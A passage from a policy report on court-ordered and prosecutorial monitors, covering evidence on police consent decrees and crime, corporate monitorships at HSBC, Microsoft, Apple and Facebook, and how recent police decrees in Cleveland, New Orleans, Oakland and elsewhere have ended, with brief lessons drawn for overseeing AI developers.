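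The most alarming estimates come from a 2020 study of 27 investigations by the economists Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer. They used synthetic controls, comparing each city with a weighted mixture of other cities whose crime had previously followed a similar course. In Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside in California, and Ferguson in Missouri, the investigation followed a killing or other incident that had gone viral. Crime rose in those five places, with an estimated total of almost 900 extra homicides, and police activity fell sharply, as the theory of de-policing predicts.

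In the other cities, where no viral incident came before the investigation, they found that crime fell afterwards and the amount of policing did not change. If federal oversight itself made officers pull back, it should have done so in those cities too. The likely cause is the public anger that followed the viral incidents. Officers also pulled back after high-profile killings by police that mostly never led to a decree. The Council on Criminal Justice describes a study of 72 such killings between 2005 and 2016, after which robberies and homicides rose by 10% to 17% and arrests for minor offences fell by 33%.

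Much of the blame that monitors get for increases in crime is also misplaced, because they start work late in the process. An investigation takes about 18 months on average, and negotiating the decree comes after that. In Chicago, more than two years passed between the Justice Department's findings and the monitor's appointment. The Manhattan Institute, a critic of the Chicago decree, found some evidence that the process leading up to the decree made crime worse, but the monitor had not yet started work and so cannot have caused that.

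In *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (2025), Romaine Campbell, an economist at Cornell University, tested the weakest step in the chain of reasoning, from fewer stops to more crime. Campbell studied Seattle, where the Justice Department investigated the police in 2011 without much public outrage beforehand. The consent decree did not come until July 2012, so the study captures the effect of scrutiny before there were any reforms or a monitor. Campbell compared neighbourhoods where policing changed a lot with those where it changed little, and Seattle with other cities.

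Officers cut the stops they made on their own initiative by 24%. Serious crime did not detectably change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. The kinds of stops they gave up may explain why. Traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity made up 55% of the total before the investigation and more than 90% of the reduction. Officers seem to have dropped the stops that did least to prevent crime, and they dropped more of them in minority neighbourhoods. They also wrote arrest reports that were 26% longer.

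The study covers only Seattle, a mostly white city. Campbell had no data on complaints against officers, so could not determine whether misconduct fell along with the stops. Campbell also acknowledges that earlier research generally supports the fear that crime rises when oversight reduces policing. But Bocar Ba and Roman Rivera, whose 2024 paper Campbell discusses, found that oversight without public outrage can reduce misconduct while leaving crime and the amount of policing unchanged.

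Rushin and Edwards have since changed their conclusion. Edwards and Rushin (2025), in *De-Policing*, repeated the analysis with updated methods and a significantly larger dataset, and looked at the share of crimes that police solve as well as crime rates. They found no evidence of de-policing. Some years after federal intervention, crime in the targeted cities had fallen relative to the control group. The reversal matters a lot because their 2017 article was one of the main academic supports for the objection.

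Police officers still make this objection. PORAC's March 2026 report compares the three years before a decree with the three years after it in Seattle, New Orleans, Albuquerque and Cleveland. Seven of the eight changes it charts in violent and property crime are increases, the largest 34.4%. But PORAC did not compare these cities with any others. The decrees date from 2012 to 2015, and violent crime rose nationally in 2015 and 2016, so each city's "after" period includes at least one year when crime was rising in places without a decree.

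PORAC's argument about staffing is stronger. More than 300 officers left the New Orleans police within two years of its decree, and by 2023 the force had 907 sworn officers, down from 1,184 in 2019. Response times rose from 51 minutes to 146 over those four years. The steepest losses came at least six years into the decree, when departments across the country were also short of officers, so the decree is at most one of the causes. It could still have made the shortage worse, and the crime studies would not necessarily show that residents waited two hours for the police.

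The remaining part of the crime objection concerns how the government chooses its cases. An investigation that begins amid public fury carries a real risk of more violence in the first year or two, though five cities are too few to show how great the risk is or how much the investigation adds to it. The Justice Department often begins investigations at such moments. The Council on Criminal Justice recommends choosing departments based on data about their use of force instead of incidents that capture media attention. That would also give researchers a fairer comparison, because fewer cities would enter the data at their worst moment.

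## What monitors of companies achieved

Researchers have much less public data on corporate monitors than on police monitors, where they can at least count killings, lawsuits and crimes. Corporate monitors' reports are mostly confidential, and often the only public sign that a monitorship went well is that prosecutors dropped the charges.

### What the Justice Department counted

In 2009 the Justice Department could not tell whether its deferred and non-prosecution agreements reformed companies. GAO found that the department generally measured its performance by the share of criminal cases it resolved favourably, which was 92% that year, with no separate figure for companies. The Criminal Division's Fraud Section counted the agreements it signed.

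GAO discussed two better measures with officials, monitors and companies: whether the company offended again, and whether it carried out the terms of its agreement. Both have problems. Officials doubted that a company should count as a repeat offender if it had broken a commodities law and later paid a bribe. They also said the department had neither the resources nor the mission to watch companies after their agreements ended. And a company can carry out every term of its agreement, such as setting up a new compliance programme, while its managers go on behaving as before.

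The department chose the second measure. In December 2010 it began reporting annually how many agreements had ended successfully and how many had not, and GAO then closed its recommendation.

By that standard, failure is very rare. Of the 152 agreements signed up to September 2009, GAO knew of one company that prosecutors had charged for breaking its agreement and two whose agreements they had extended. A department official took this as a sign that the agreements worked. It could also mean that prosecutors seldom declare a breach, since doing so means admitting that their own settlement failed and preparing for a trial. Ten of the 12 judges GAO consulted had dismissed the charges after being told that the company had complied, and they described no check of their own.

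### Fewer violations while the monitor is there

Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023), in *Out of Site, Out of Mind*, studied whether companies offended again. They collected 193 agreements that the Justice Department made with publicly listed companies between 2001 and 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. They counted later violations of nearly every kind, from bribery to pollution, and compared companies that had a monitor with those that signed an agreement without one, using a difference-in-differences analysis.

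While the monitor was on site, the monitored companies committed 18% to 25% fewer violations than the others. The average company in the sample had 46 violations over the whole period, so that is roughly 8 to 12 fewer per company. After the monitor left, violations returned to their level before the agreement.

This evidence is stronger than that from the police studies. The two groups had similar records before their agreements, and the result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies on their characteristics and on the text of their agreements. Whether a company got a monitor also depended partly on which administration was in office. That makes monitorships fragile, but it helps researchers because some similar companies were treated differently for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

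Regulators might also have gone easier on companies that already had a monitor, which would lower the count of violations without any change in behaviour. Gallo and colleagues checked this for companies that the Environmental Protection Agency inspects, and found no drop in inspections. The true effect could also be larger than the estimate, because a monitor may reveal violations that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

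Companies with severe offences were more likely to get a monitor, and matching cannot rule out differences that the data do not record. Foreign bribery cases account for 27 of the 59 monitors in the sample, and a monitor who is good at stopping bribes may be no use at finding a flaw in software.

To find out how monitors had their effect, Gallo and colleagues used machine learning to score how executives talked about ethics and compliance in their unscripted answers to investors' questions on earnings calls. The scores improved at monitored companies only while the monitor was there. Executives can talk about ethics without meaning it, so this is weak evidence about a company's culture, but the timing fits the violations data. Changes lasted longer where the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer.

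The monitors cost about 2% of a company's net income. Monitored companies also later filed fewer and less valuable patents, and this effect did persist. An AI developer would bring up that finding in court, but an enforcing party that thought the developer was moving too fast might not see the decline as a drawback.

If the benefit lasts only as long as the monitor does, a government that stops a five-year monitorship after two years gives up most of what it would have gained.

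### HSBC and the secrecy of monitor reports

The public can learn little even about a very large case such as that of HSBC, the London-based bank. In December 2012 HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement after its American arm had let through about $881 million in drug money and the group had broken US sanctions. It forfeited $1.256 billion and accepted a monitor, Michael Cherkasky. In a post on Oxford's law blog, the law professor Brandon Garrett (2016) attributed the unusual length of the monitoring to how poor the bank's compliance had been.

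Cherkasky could ask for any document or employee he reasonably needed, and also reported to the Federal Reserve and the British regulator. His first annual follow-up report, from January 2015, is still secret. It runs to more than a thousand pages and covers operations in six countries.

Most of what the public knows about it is due to John Gleeson, the federal judge in the case. The law normally requires a criminal trial within 70 days, and prosecutors asked Gleeson only to suspend that deadline. He agreed in July 2013 on the condition that he would oversee how the parties carried out the agreement, writing that the court was not "a potted plant". He ordered the government to file public updates every quarter.

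In 2014 the monitor reported unreliable customer data and weak systems for spotting suspicious transactions. In 2015 he reported that progress had been too slow on corporate culture and compliance technology. He also reported conduct that the bank's policies could not have revealed. Senior managers in one business had pushed back against the bank's internal auditors, and a final audit report came out more favourable than it would otherwise have been. HSBC's leaders moved to reassign the people responsible and cut part of their bonuses.

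Late in 2015 Hubert Moore, who had his own complaint against HSBC, wrote to Gleeson about the monitor's report. Gleeson treated the letter as a request to unseal the report and ordered its release with sensitive parts blacked out. *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, by Martinez (then writing as Root), observed that the debate over publishing such reports had been largely academic until then. The bank and the government both appealed.

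In *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A.* (2017), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed Gleeson's decision. It reasoned that the Constitution makes the executive branch responsible for enforcing the law, and that courts presume prosecutors do this properly. Unless someone shows impropriety, a judge may not supervise how the parties carry out a deferred prosecution agreement. The judge can arraign the company, check that the agreement is not a way to evade the deadline for trial, and rule on disputes. Since Gleeson had no power to supervise the agreement, the monitor's report was not relevant to any decision he had to make, so it was not a court record that the public had a right to see.

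The ruling's reasoning applies beyond secrecy, and under it a judge could do very little if a new administration lost interest in the monitor. The Second Circuit covers only New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but Martinez said in a 2023 interview for Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* that appeals courts had overwhelmingly rejected other trial judges' attempts to intervene.

The court pointed out that the public could still ask for the report under the Freedom of Information Act. The journalist Jason Leopold and BuzzFeed did so in 2019. In January 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *Leopold v. DOJ* (2026), allowed the Justice Department to withhold every page. The judge had read the version with Gleeson's redactions and thought they largely removed the risk of helping criminals. He also saw no explanation of why the bank's weaknesses from 2015 would still shake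 public confidence. But foreign regulators had let the monitor see client information on the understanding that it would stay confidential, and he accepted that publishing any of the report could make them less willing to help future monitors. Leopold and BuzzFeed have appealed, and banking groups argue for secrecy in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026).

In December 2017 prosecutors asked the court to dismiss the charges because HSBC had complied with its agreement. They may well have been right, but outsiders can't check that judgment against the monitor's reports. The summaries that are available exist because a judge claimed a power that the appeals court held he didn't have.

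Some secrecy is justified. Employees speak more freely to a monitor when they don't expect their words to be published, and a report on a bank's weak points could help money launderers, just as one on an AI developer's could help hackers. Companies also have a self-interested reason. A monitor named Ray told the Daily Journal that companies were fervent about confidentiality because they feared shareholders' lawyers would use his findings against them.

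Martinez proposes keeping the existing reports confidential and adding a short public one when the monitorship ends. It would explain what the monitor did, what the company did and why anyone should trust the company now. She opposes requiring publication of the existing reports because monitors might then write less down and brief the government orally. Publication is possible, since Volkswagen's criminal settlement over cheating on diesel emissions tests required the monitor's reports to be public.

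But a public report due only at the end might never appear if a new administration dismisses the monitor in the second year. A duty to publish every year would give the public findings it could use to hold a new administration to account. It would also mean more work for the monitor and more disputes over what to black out.

### Microsoft's technical committee

Three technology cases left a fuller public record and are the nearest precedents for AI. Microsoft's is the longest. The Clinton administration and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly, and won an order to break up the company. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out the break-up order. The Bush administration settled that November. Nine states joined the settlement, while nine others and the District of Columbia held out for stricter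 terms. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the final judgments in November 2002, and they were to last five years.

The judgments barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software, and made it share technical information that rivals needed to work with Windows. A technical committee of three software experts checked compliance. Microsoft chose one member, the plaintiffs chose another, and those two chose the third. The committee had permanent offices on Microsoft's campus and could interview employees, inspect documents, study the source code and hire its own staff, all at Microsoft's expense. It reported to the plaintiffs every six months. But nobody could use its findings as evidence in court and its members could not testify, so if Microsoft resisted, the plaintiffs would have to prove the violation from scratch.

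The committee's hardest job was checking Microsoft's documentation of its communications protocols, the rules by which Windows computers exchange messages with Microsoft's servers. Microsoft had to license these protocols so that a rival's server could work with Windows as well as its own did. A reader can't easily see what documentation leaves out, so the committee's engineers tried to write working software from it and compared it with the messages that Windows computers actually sent. They logged each error, and the parties reported the running totals to the court.

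As errors accumulated, Microsoft agreed in 2006 to rewrite the documentation and to extend this part of the judgments by two years. In January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the rest to match, reasoning that the provisions were meant to operate together and that the documentation was years late. She said the extension was not a punishment. A group of states had asked for it, and the Justice Department had opposed it. In 2009, under a new administration, the department, the states and Microsoft agreed on a further extension to May 2011, when the oversight ended.

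States had already made a difference in 2007, when Google complained that Windows Vista's built-in search put rival desktop search programs at a disadvantage. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division urged state officials to reject the complaint, but some states pursued it, and Microsoft agreed to let users choose a different default desktop search program.

The committee got Microsoft to produce much better documentation than it had on its own, although European regulators were pressing for similar disclosures at the same time. It is much less clear whether this made the market more competitive. The largest threats to Windows in those years came from the web and then from smartphones, and the judgments had little to do with either. A monitor enforces the duties in the order, and by 2011 the 2002 order no longer fit the industry well. An order for AI developers would probably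 become outdated sooner, because AI is moving faster than software did then.

### Apple's e-books monitor

In July 2013 Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered two years of monitoring and in October appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to assess Apple's antitrust policies and training.

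Apple fought Bromwich almost at once. He charged $1,100 an hour, brought in an antitrust lawyer at $1,025 an hour, and billed more than $138,000 for his first two weeks. He also asked for early interviews with senior executives and board members. Apple argued that he should not hold these interviews before the new policies were due, and that hourly billing gave him a financial interest in a wide investigation. Judge Cote refused to suspend the monitorship.

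In February 2014 the Second Circuit also let him continue, but it read his mandate narrowly. He could examine whether Apple had suitable policies and was teaching them effectively, but not whether employees were obeying antitrust law. In 2015 the same court refused to disqualify him, though it criticised him for submitting a sworn statement against Apple alongside the government's filing.

The Justice Department recommended in October 2015 ending Apple's monitorship on schedule. It said Apple now had meaningful antitrust policies and training, which it had lacked before, but had never really cooperated with the monitor. Cote agreed.

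By the levels used in Chicago's police decree, Bromwich could check Apple's compliance at the first two, policy and training, but had no power to check the third. The record therefore shows that Apple improved its programme, but not whether its executives negotiated differently afterwards. The dispute over fees also took up much of the first few months. Agreeing a cap on fees and a written scope before the appointment would have removed Apple's easiest arguments.

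### Facebook's privacy assessors

Facebook's outside assessors had no such fights with the company. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised a 20-year order that settled charges that Facebook had misled users about their privacy. It required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have it independently assessed, first after six months and then every two years. Facebook hired the assessor, but the FTC had to approve the choice and the order defined the assessor's job, so the assessor counts as a monitor, though a weak one.

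PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm, did the first three assessments, which together covered August 2012 to February 2017. Each time it concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

During the same years, an app built by the researcher Aleksandr Kogan collected data on as many as 87 million people. Most of them had never used the app, but Facebook's rules at the time let apps collect information about a user's friends. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Facebook learned about the transfer from press reports in December 2015, more than a year before the period covered by the third assessment ended. The transfer became a public scandal in March 2018.

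The assessors had largely tested whether Facebook was operating the controls it had described. An assessor doing this can confirm that every developer accepted the platform's terms before receiving data, but Kogan's app would have passed that check. To find the problem, the assessors would have had to pick some apps and trace where their data went.

PricewaterhouseCoopers may have done everything the order required, in which case the order was the bigger failure. The FTC received all three assessments and could have demanded more. The public could have pressed it to do so, but saw only heavily redacted copies. In 2019 the FTC charged Facebook with violating the 2012 order, partly by failing to screen developers properly before giving them access to data. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty.

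### Testing the product or checking the paperwork

The technical committee found the errors in Microsoft's protocol documents because its engineers used the documents for their intended purpose and watched what went wrong. An assessor like Facebook's would probably have asked whether Microsoft had a process for writing the documents, whether the process had an owner, and whether staff followed it. Microsoft might well have passed that review, and rivals still could not have built a working server.

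That kind of test needs a duty whose breach is easy to see, such as "give rivals enough information to build compatible software". A failure to "maintain a reasonable privacy programme" is usually harder to see. The test also needs people with the right skills. GAO found that 23 of the 42 people who served as monitors under the agreements it studied had previously worked for the Justice Department. Martinez noted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that lawyers still get most of these posts, even where the failure was in engineering.

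It is harder to say how much the method of selecting a monitor matters. The lawyer Neil Getnick argued in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Interview with Neil Getnick* (2024) that letting a company propose its own monitor creates a "race to the bottom", and that the government should offer a list for the company to choose from. Facebook's experience fits this argument, but Microsoft picked one of the three members of its committee, which still produced years of unwelcome findings. Sharing the choice may be enough to keep a monitor independent, provided that the company does not control the majority.

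The FTC seems to have reached a similar view about testing. Its 2019 settlement with Facebook requires the assessor to do its own fact-finding, sampling and testing, and forbids it to rely mainly on what management says. The FTC can also remove the assessor. These are large improvements, but the settlement has no equivalent of the states that kept Microsoft's oversight going in 2008. If the FTC's leaders lose interest in the assessor's findings, no other party to the order can take those findings to a judge.

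## How court-ordered oversight of police departments ends

Most police monitors work under a judge who has to agree before the oversight stops. That protection begins only when the judge signs the consent decree. Until then, the Justice Department can drop its case much as any other plaintiff can. After the signature, it can still ask the judge to end the decree, and if the city agrees, the judge hears no argument for keeping it.

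### Before the judge signs

A federal police case usually starts with an investigation, followed by published findings, negotiations, and a lawsuit filed together with a proposed decree. The judge then holds a hearing on whether the terms are fair and decides whether to sign the decree. An election can happen at any stage of this process.

In Baltimore, the presidency changed hands after the two sides had agreed on a decree but before a judge approved it. The city and the Obama administration's Justice Department signed the proposed decree on 12 January 2017, eight days before Donald Trump took office. In early April the department asked Judge James Bredar to postpone the public hearing by 90 days so that its new leaders could reconsider. The city objected. Bredar refused the delay, held the hearing and signed the decree on 7 April. He reasoned that the two sides had already bound themselves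 to the terms, so the only question was whether the court needed more time to study them, and it did not.

The Justice Department had asked for more time, not dismissal, so Bredar never had to decide whether it could withdraw from the agreement. The decree was still in force when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

By then the Biden administration had filed lawsuits and proposed decrees for Louisville and Minneapolis, where police had killed Breonna Taylor and George Floyd in 2020. No judge had approved either decree when the Justice Department announced on 21 May 2025 that it would drop both cases, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Justice Dept. moves to cancel police reform settlements*. The Minneapolis court had granted the new administration's requests for more time, so that city's proposed decree had waited unsigned for 135 days, compared with 85 days for Baltimore's.

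A judge still had to approve the dismissals, but judges have little reason to refuse. Although a court can enforce an order it has already made, it can't easily force a plaintiff to prove a case the plaintiff has abandoned, and the 1994 law lets only the Attorney General sue. The Minneapolis judge dismissed the case within a week.

The U.S. Department of Justice asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which prevents it from bringing the same claims again. A later attorney general who wanted the Minneapolis decree back would have to open a new investigation and find a pattern of violations in more recent conduct. Both mayors promised to continue the reforms on their own.

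In six other places the Justice Department did not need a judge's approval to withdraw, because it had published findings but had not yet sued. It closed its investigations of the police in Phoenix, Memphis, Trenton, Oklahoma City and Mount Vernon, New York, and of the Louisiana State Police, and retracted the findings. The Marshall Project's *As Trump Abandons Police Reforms, These Local Officials Vow to Press On* reports that Memphis had held off from an agreement because of the cost and scope of federal oversight. The Memphis investigation had ended only in December 2024, so the city avoided an agreement by holding off for less than six months. Any organisation negotiating with a government that may soon lose office has the same incentive to delay.

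### The legal test after the judge signs

A signed decree usually has a termination clause, and a city that meets its terms can end the decree that way. The other way is through Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(b)(5), which lets a court release a party from a final judgment if the party has satisfied it, if it rests on an earlier judgment that a court has since overturned, or if enforcing it would no longer be fair. Most of the arguments are about fairness, which two Supreme Court decisions govern.

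In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the sheriff in charge of a Boston jail wanted to put two inmates in cells that a decree reserved for one. The Supreme Court held that anyone who wants to change a decree must first show a significant change in the facts or the law, and that finding the decree inconvenient is not a sufficient reason. The judge then asks whether the proposed change fits the new circumstances.

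*Horne v. Flores* (2009) was about Arizona's teaching of pupils who were still learning English. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court told judges to be flexible with long-running orders against public institutions, partly because such orders can tie newly elected officials to their predecessors' policies. Once a state has achieved an order's aim and put a "durable remedy" in place, a judge should normally end the order.

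The two decisions can lead to different results. Suppose a city's officers used excessive force, and its decree requires a computer system that flags officers who attract many complaints. Ten years later the excessive force has stopped, but the city has never built the system. A judge who starts from *Horne* may release the city because nobody is still violating the Constitution, while a judge who starts from the decree may refuse because the city has not built the system it promised.

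Judges in police cases have mostly started their analysis from *Rufo*, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Order* (2026), a ruling on Cleveland's decree. New Orleans asked to be released from its decree six months after the court entered it. The judge refused in 2013, and an appeals court agreed. Detroit asked in 2014 to end monitoring of its use-of-force rules, and lost. In 2021 a judge released the US Virgin Islands police from the training section of their decree after three years of substantial compliance.

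Prisons are covered by a different law, the Prison Litigation Reform Act, which Congress passed in 1996 to limit court control of prisons and jails. A prison system can ask to end an order two years after the court approves it, and again one year after each refusal. The order ends unless the judge finds in writing that a violation of federal rights continues and that the order goes no further than necessary to correct it. If the judge takes too long, the law automatically suspends the order while the request is pending.

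The prison law puts the burden on whoever wants oversight to continue. Once a defendant challenges a prison order, it lapses unless a judge acts, whereas a police decree stays in force by default. Congress could extend the prison rule to police departments or companies, and a monitor protected by a judge today would then have to justify the job every year or two.

### The federal review of existing decrees

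In April 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to review the more than a dozen police decrees already in force. The Justice Department could not cancel them by itself, so it joined cities in asking judges to end them.

Two of the requests were not very controversial. A judge ended Albuquerque's oversight in May 2025, after the department reached the required level of compliance and maintained it. Seattle's 2012 decree ended that September, two years after a judge found that the city had complied with most of it. Oversight of both cities would probably have ended at about the same time under any administration.

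New Orleans is a clearer example of what can happen when the federal government changes its mind. On 14 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, Judge Susie Morgan refused the city's request to end its decree. She approved the city and the Justice Department's joint plan to wind down oversight over two years, as ABC News' *Judge says the New Orleans Police Department can begin the process* reported. The city appealed against the refusal.

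In September the city and the department, now under new leadership, returned with a joint request to end the decree. Morgan could not grant it while the case was on appeal, so they asked how she would rule if the appeals court sent the case back. On 9 October, according to the timeline kept by the Office of the Consent Decree Monitor, she answered that she would grant the request. She ended the decree on 19 November, ten months into the two-year wind-down.

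Morgan found that the department's progress justified the decision although the wind-down work was incomplete, according to *Federal Oversight of New Orleans Police Force Ends after 12 Years* (2025). In *Final Report of the Consent Decree Monitor* (2025), the monitor, Jonathan Aronie, gave several reasons for optimism, including clearer policies and a fairer disciplinary system. But he urged the department to get a modern system for spotting problem officers within six months and to deal with staff shortages in the bureau that audits its work. Fourteen more months of oversight would have let a monitor check whether it did both.

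Cleveland's request got the opposite answer. On 19 February 2026 the city and the Justice Department told Judge Solomon Oliver that the police had achieved substantial compliance and a durable remedy, though no monitor had found this. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Joins Cleveland in Seeking End to Police Consent Decree* (2026) pointed out that the motion came before the monitor had said the city had met all its requirements.

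The two sides argued that Cleveland had met the core requirements on force, crisis intervention, and searches and seizures. The decree also covers supervision, accountability and community engagement, but they said the Constitution does not require those reforms, so it would be unfair to keep enforcing them. This was nearly the same as the argument in *Horne*, and it resembles the test judges must apply under the prison law.

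Oliver rejected it on 8 May. He held that *Horne* had not replaced the *Rufo* test and that the city had agreed to the whole decree, not just three sections of it. He found that the police had not fully complied even with those three, and that the two sides had not addressed the decree's requirement that the city sustain compliance for a set period. Monitors had formally assessed 174 of 326 paragraphs, and 53 had reached the required level, about 16% of the total.

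Some of the claims in the motion conflicted with the monitor's ratings. The two sides said the police had taken "meaningful steps" on performance evaluations and promotions, but when they filed the motion, the monitor rated the police non-compliant with all seven paragraphs on that subject.

Oliver had to find such gaps himself, because both parties wanted the same result. He considered asking the monitor for a neutral response but decided against it. He also refused a brief from the Cleveland Community Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, which warned against "premature termination", as Signal Cleveland (2026) reported. He too called the motion premature, relying on years of monitors' reports already in the court's files. Without those reports, a judge would have little basis for doubting two parties who agree.

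Cleveland began challenging its police monitor's bills in late 2024 and appealed when it lost most of the dispute. It also attacked the method behind the monitor's twice-yearly reports. Federal lawyers at first sided with the monitor, calling that attack "yet another distraction", and three of them left the case a few days later, according to Signal Cleveland, a local news site. Karl Racine, the third person to hold the post, resigned in 2025.

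A federal lawyer, Jonas Geissler, told the court that the request was based on the facts and had nothing to do with Trump's policies. Cleveland's mayor, Justin Bibb, is a Democrat who had his own reasons for wanting the decree to end, so the city did not join the motion as a favour to the president. But the change in the Justice Department's leadership probably did make a difference, because the department's lawyers had been defending the monitor the year before, and the ratings in early 2026 did not support the claim they signed.

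The department appealed in early July. The appeals court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee will have to decide whether a city must keep the promises in its decree or only stop violating federal law. The department has a real argument, because in 2013 the same court let Tennessee leave a decree on children's health care in a decision that relied heavily on *Horne*. Cleveland asked for the same outcome as the department, so unless it changes its position, the court may have to appoint an outside lawyer to defend Oliver's ruling.

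Other local governments are moving towards ending their decrees. Ferguson, Missouri, has been under one since 2016. *Ferguson plans for end of federal police oversight* (Brown, 2026) describes a "readiness document" for phasing out the monitoring, though the city had not yet shown that it met the requirements. In November, Suffolk County in New York and the federal government asked a judge to end a 40-year-old decree on police hiring. *Suffolk police and federal government ask judge to end 40-year-old consent decree* (Guion, Fuller and Baumbach, 2026) quotes the motion's claim that the county had complied "in all material respects".

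| Place | Who could enforce the decree | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque | Justice Department | Ended in May 2025 on a joint request |
| Seattle | Justice Department | Ended in September 2025 on a joint request |
| New Orleans | Justice Department | Ended in November 2025 on a joint request, during a two-year wind-down |
| Cleveland | Justice Department | In force after the judge refused a joint request; appeal filed in July 2026 |
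| Ferguson | Justice Department | In force; city planning its exit |
| Suffolk County | Justice Department | Joint request filed in November 2026 |
| Chicago | Illinois attorney general, with some rights for a coalition of reform groups | In force |
| Oakland | Private plaintiffs | Ended in September 2026 without opposition from the plaintiffs |

Judges have so far granted three of the four joint requests they have decided in these cities, and refused the one from the city with the weakest record of compliance. Four rulings are too few to predict much about how the next judge will rule, but they suggest that the department's support can end oversight sooner for a city that has nearly finished, and is not enough for a city that has a long way to go.

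### Chicago and Oakland

The federal review could not cover Chicago's decree because the federal government is not a party to it. The Justice Department opposed the decree in 2018, but only as an outsider giving the judge its opinion. The police union tried to join the case to fight the decree, but an appeals court ruled in January 2019 that it had waited too long. Since then Chicago has had three mayors and the country has changed presidents twice, and the decree remains in force.

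Chicago's decree has survived a policy reversal in Washington, but whether it would survive one in Illinois is a guess, because Kwame Raoul has been attorney general for the whole life of the decree. A successor who disliked it could join the city in asking the judge to end it, as the Justice Department did in Cleveland. The coalition of reform groups could then use its own enforcement rights to object, which nobody in Cleveland was in a position to do.

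Court oversight of Oakland's police did not depend on any elected official. In 2000 a new officer reported that a group of colleagues, known as the Riders, had beaten people and planted evidence. A class action by 119 people led to an $11 million settlement in 2003 and 51 reforms, which a monitor and a federal judge oversaw. The plaintiffs' lawyers could go back to court whatever the Justice Department's position, and the case continued under four presidents. It became the longest police oversight in US history, according to ABC News' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland police department after 23 years* (2026).

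The length of the case partly reflects how often the city's police leadership changed. Oakland has had 16 police chiefs in about two decades, and fired one in 2023 after an investigation into how the department had handled officers' misconduct. In May 2026 the monitor, Robert Warshaw, reported for the first time that the police had complied with all 51 reforms.

In September Warshaw reported that the department was no longer meeting the requirement to finish 85% of its investigations into serious misconduct within 180 days. Civil rights groups asked Judge William Orrick to wait at least another year before ending oversight. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out the shortfall at the hearing but did not oppose ending it. The police chief said many of the late cases were complicated shootings by officers. Orrick said it was important for the court to "get out of the way" and ended the monitoring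 on 29 September.

Orrick's decision was defensible. Serious cases are few, so a handful of slow investigations can decide whether a department passes. In a group of 20, three late investigations leave 85% on time, and a fourth lowers that to 80%. A judge who required a city to meet every target at all times might never end oversight. But prompt investigation of serious misconduct was one of the case's main concerns, and the department fell behind within four months of the first clean report. Orrick accepted a much shorter record of full compliance than Oliver would have required in Cleveland.

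The bigger difference between the two cases was on the plaintiffs' side. Oakland's plaintiffs had spent 23 years pressing the city, so the judge had some reason to trust their lawyers when they stopped objecting. The groups that wanted another year had no such standing. John Burris, a civil rights lawyer long involved in the case, said at the hearing that what mattered was whether the reforms would stand "the test of time".

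### The federal argument against police decrees

When the Justice Department dropped the Minneapolis and Louisville cases, it gave reasons that apply to police decrees in general. It argued in part that the Biden administration had treated statistical disparities as proof of intentional discrimination and had relied on flawed methods and incomplete data.

The point about disparities has some merit. If Black residents make up 20% of a city and half of the people its officers stop, the gap could come from bias, from where the police patrol, or from both. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids intentional discrimination. The gap alone does not prove intent, so a decree based only on it would be vulnerable in court.

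But many of the retracted findings did not depend on comparing racial groups. The Marshall Project lists invalid search warrants in Louisville, stops without legal grounds in Trenton, unjustified strip searches in Mount Vernon and the destruction of homeless people's belongings in Phoenix. The department's announcement withdrew them all without explaining what was wrong with each. Kristen Clarke, who led the civil rights division under Biden, responded that career lawyers ran the investigations and used body-camera footage and information from officers as well as data.

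Some statistical evidence also favours decrees. An analysis by the Mapping Police Violence database found that nearly three-quarters of 18 departments with reform agreements (about 13) had reduced their use of force, compared with half of all agencies nationwide. If each department had an even chance of a reduction, 13 or more would have one about one time in 20. The result is mildly encouraging, but like most research on decrees, it does little to establish cause.

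The complaint about cost is easier to support. The reform order for the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, has cost more than $350 million, which influenced officials in Phoenix, the county's largest city, when they faced a possible decree of their own. Harmeet Dhillon, who leads the civil rights division under Trump, said an "industry" of monitors was "ripping off the taxpayers". But monitors' fees are usually a small share of a decree's cost, as in Chicago. The rest mostly goes to training, staff and equipment, some of which a city would have needed anyway. Judges can also cut monitors' fees. In Cleveland, Oliver allowed the monitor only 75% of the disputed charges for time spent preparing bills.

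Dhillon's main objection is that decrees transfer control of policing from local communities to unelected people. The Supreme Court took a similar concern seriously in *Horne*, because a mayor who signs a decree also binds later mayors.

But the argument for local control doesn't settle whether a decree should end, because local officials and voters have wanted different things at different times. Minneapolis's elected leaders had agreed to the decree and objected when the Justice Department dropped it. In Cleveland, a previous mayor was among those who asked for the federal investigation, and in 2021 voters gave the civilian commission more power and required the city to have the change written into the decree. Bibb, also elected, later asked for the decree to end.

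The Justice Department also objected that the proposed decrees went far beyond the misconduct it had alleged, into hiring, staffing, discipline and performance reviews. A narrower order would be cheaper and end sooner. Cleveland tried a narrow agreement in 2004, when it agreed after an earlier federal investigation to change its policy on force and how it reviewed shootings by officers. The agreement ended in 2005, after the Justice Department found that the city had complied. When federal investigators returned in 2013, they found a pattern of unconstitutional force, and some of the problems with civilian complaints that they had noted a decade earlier had worsened.

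## How corporate monitorships and agency orders end

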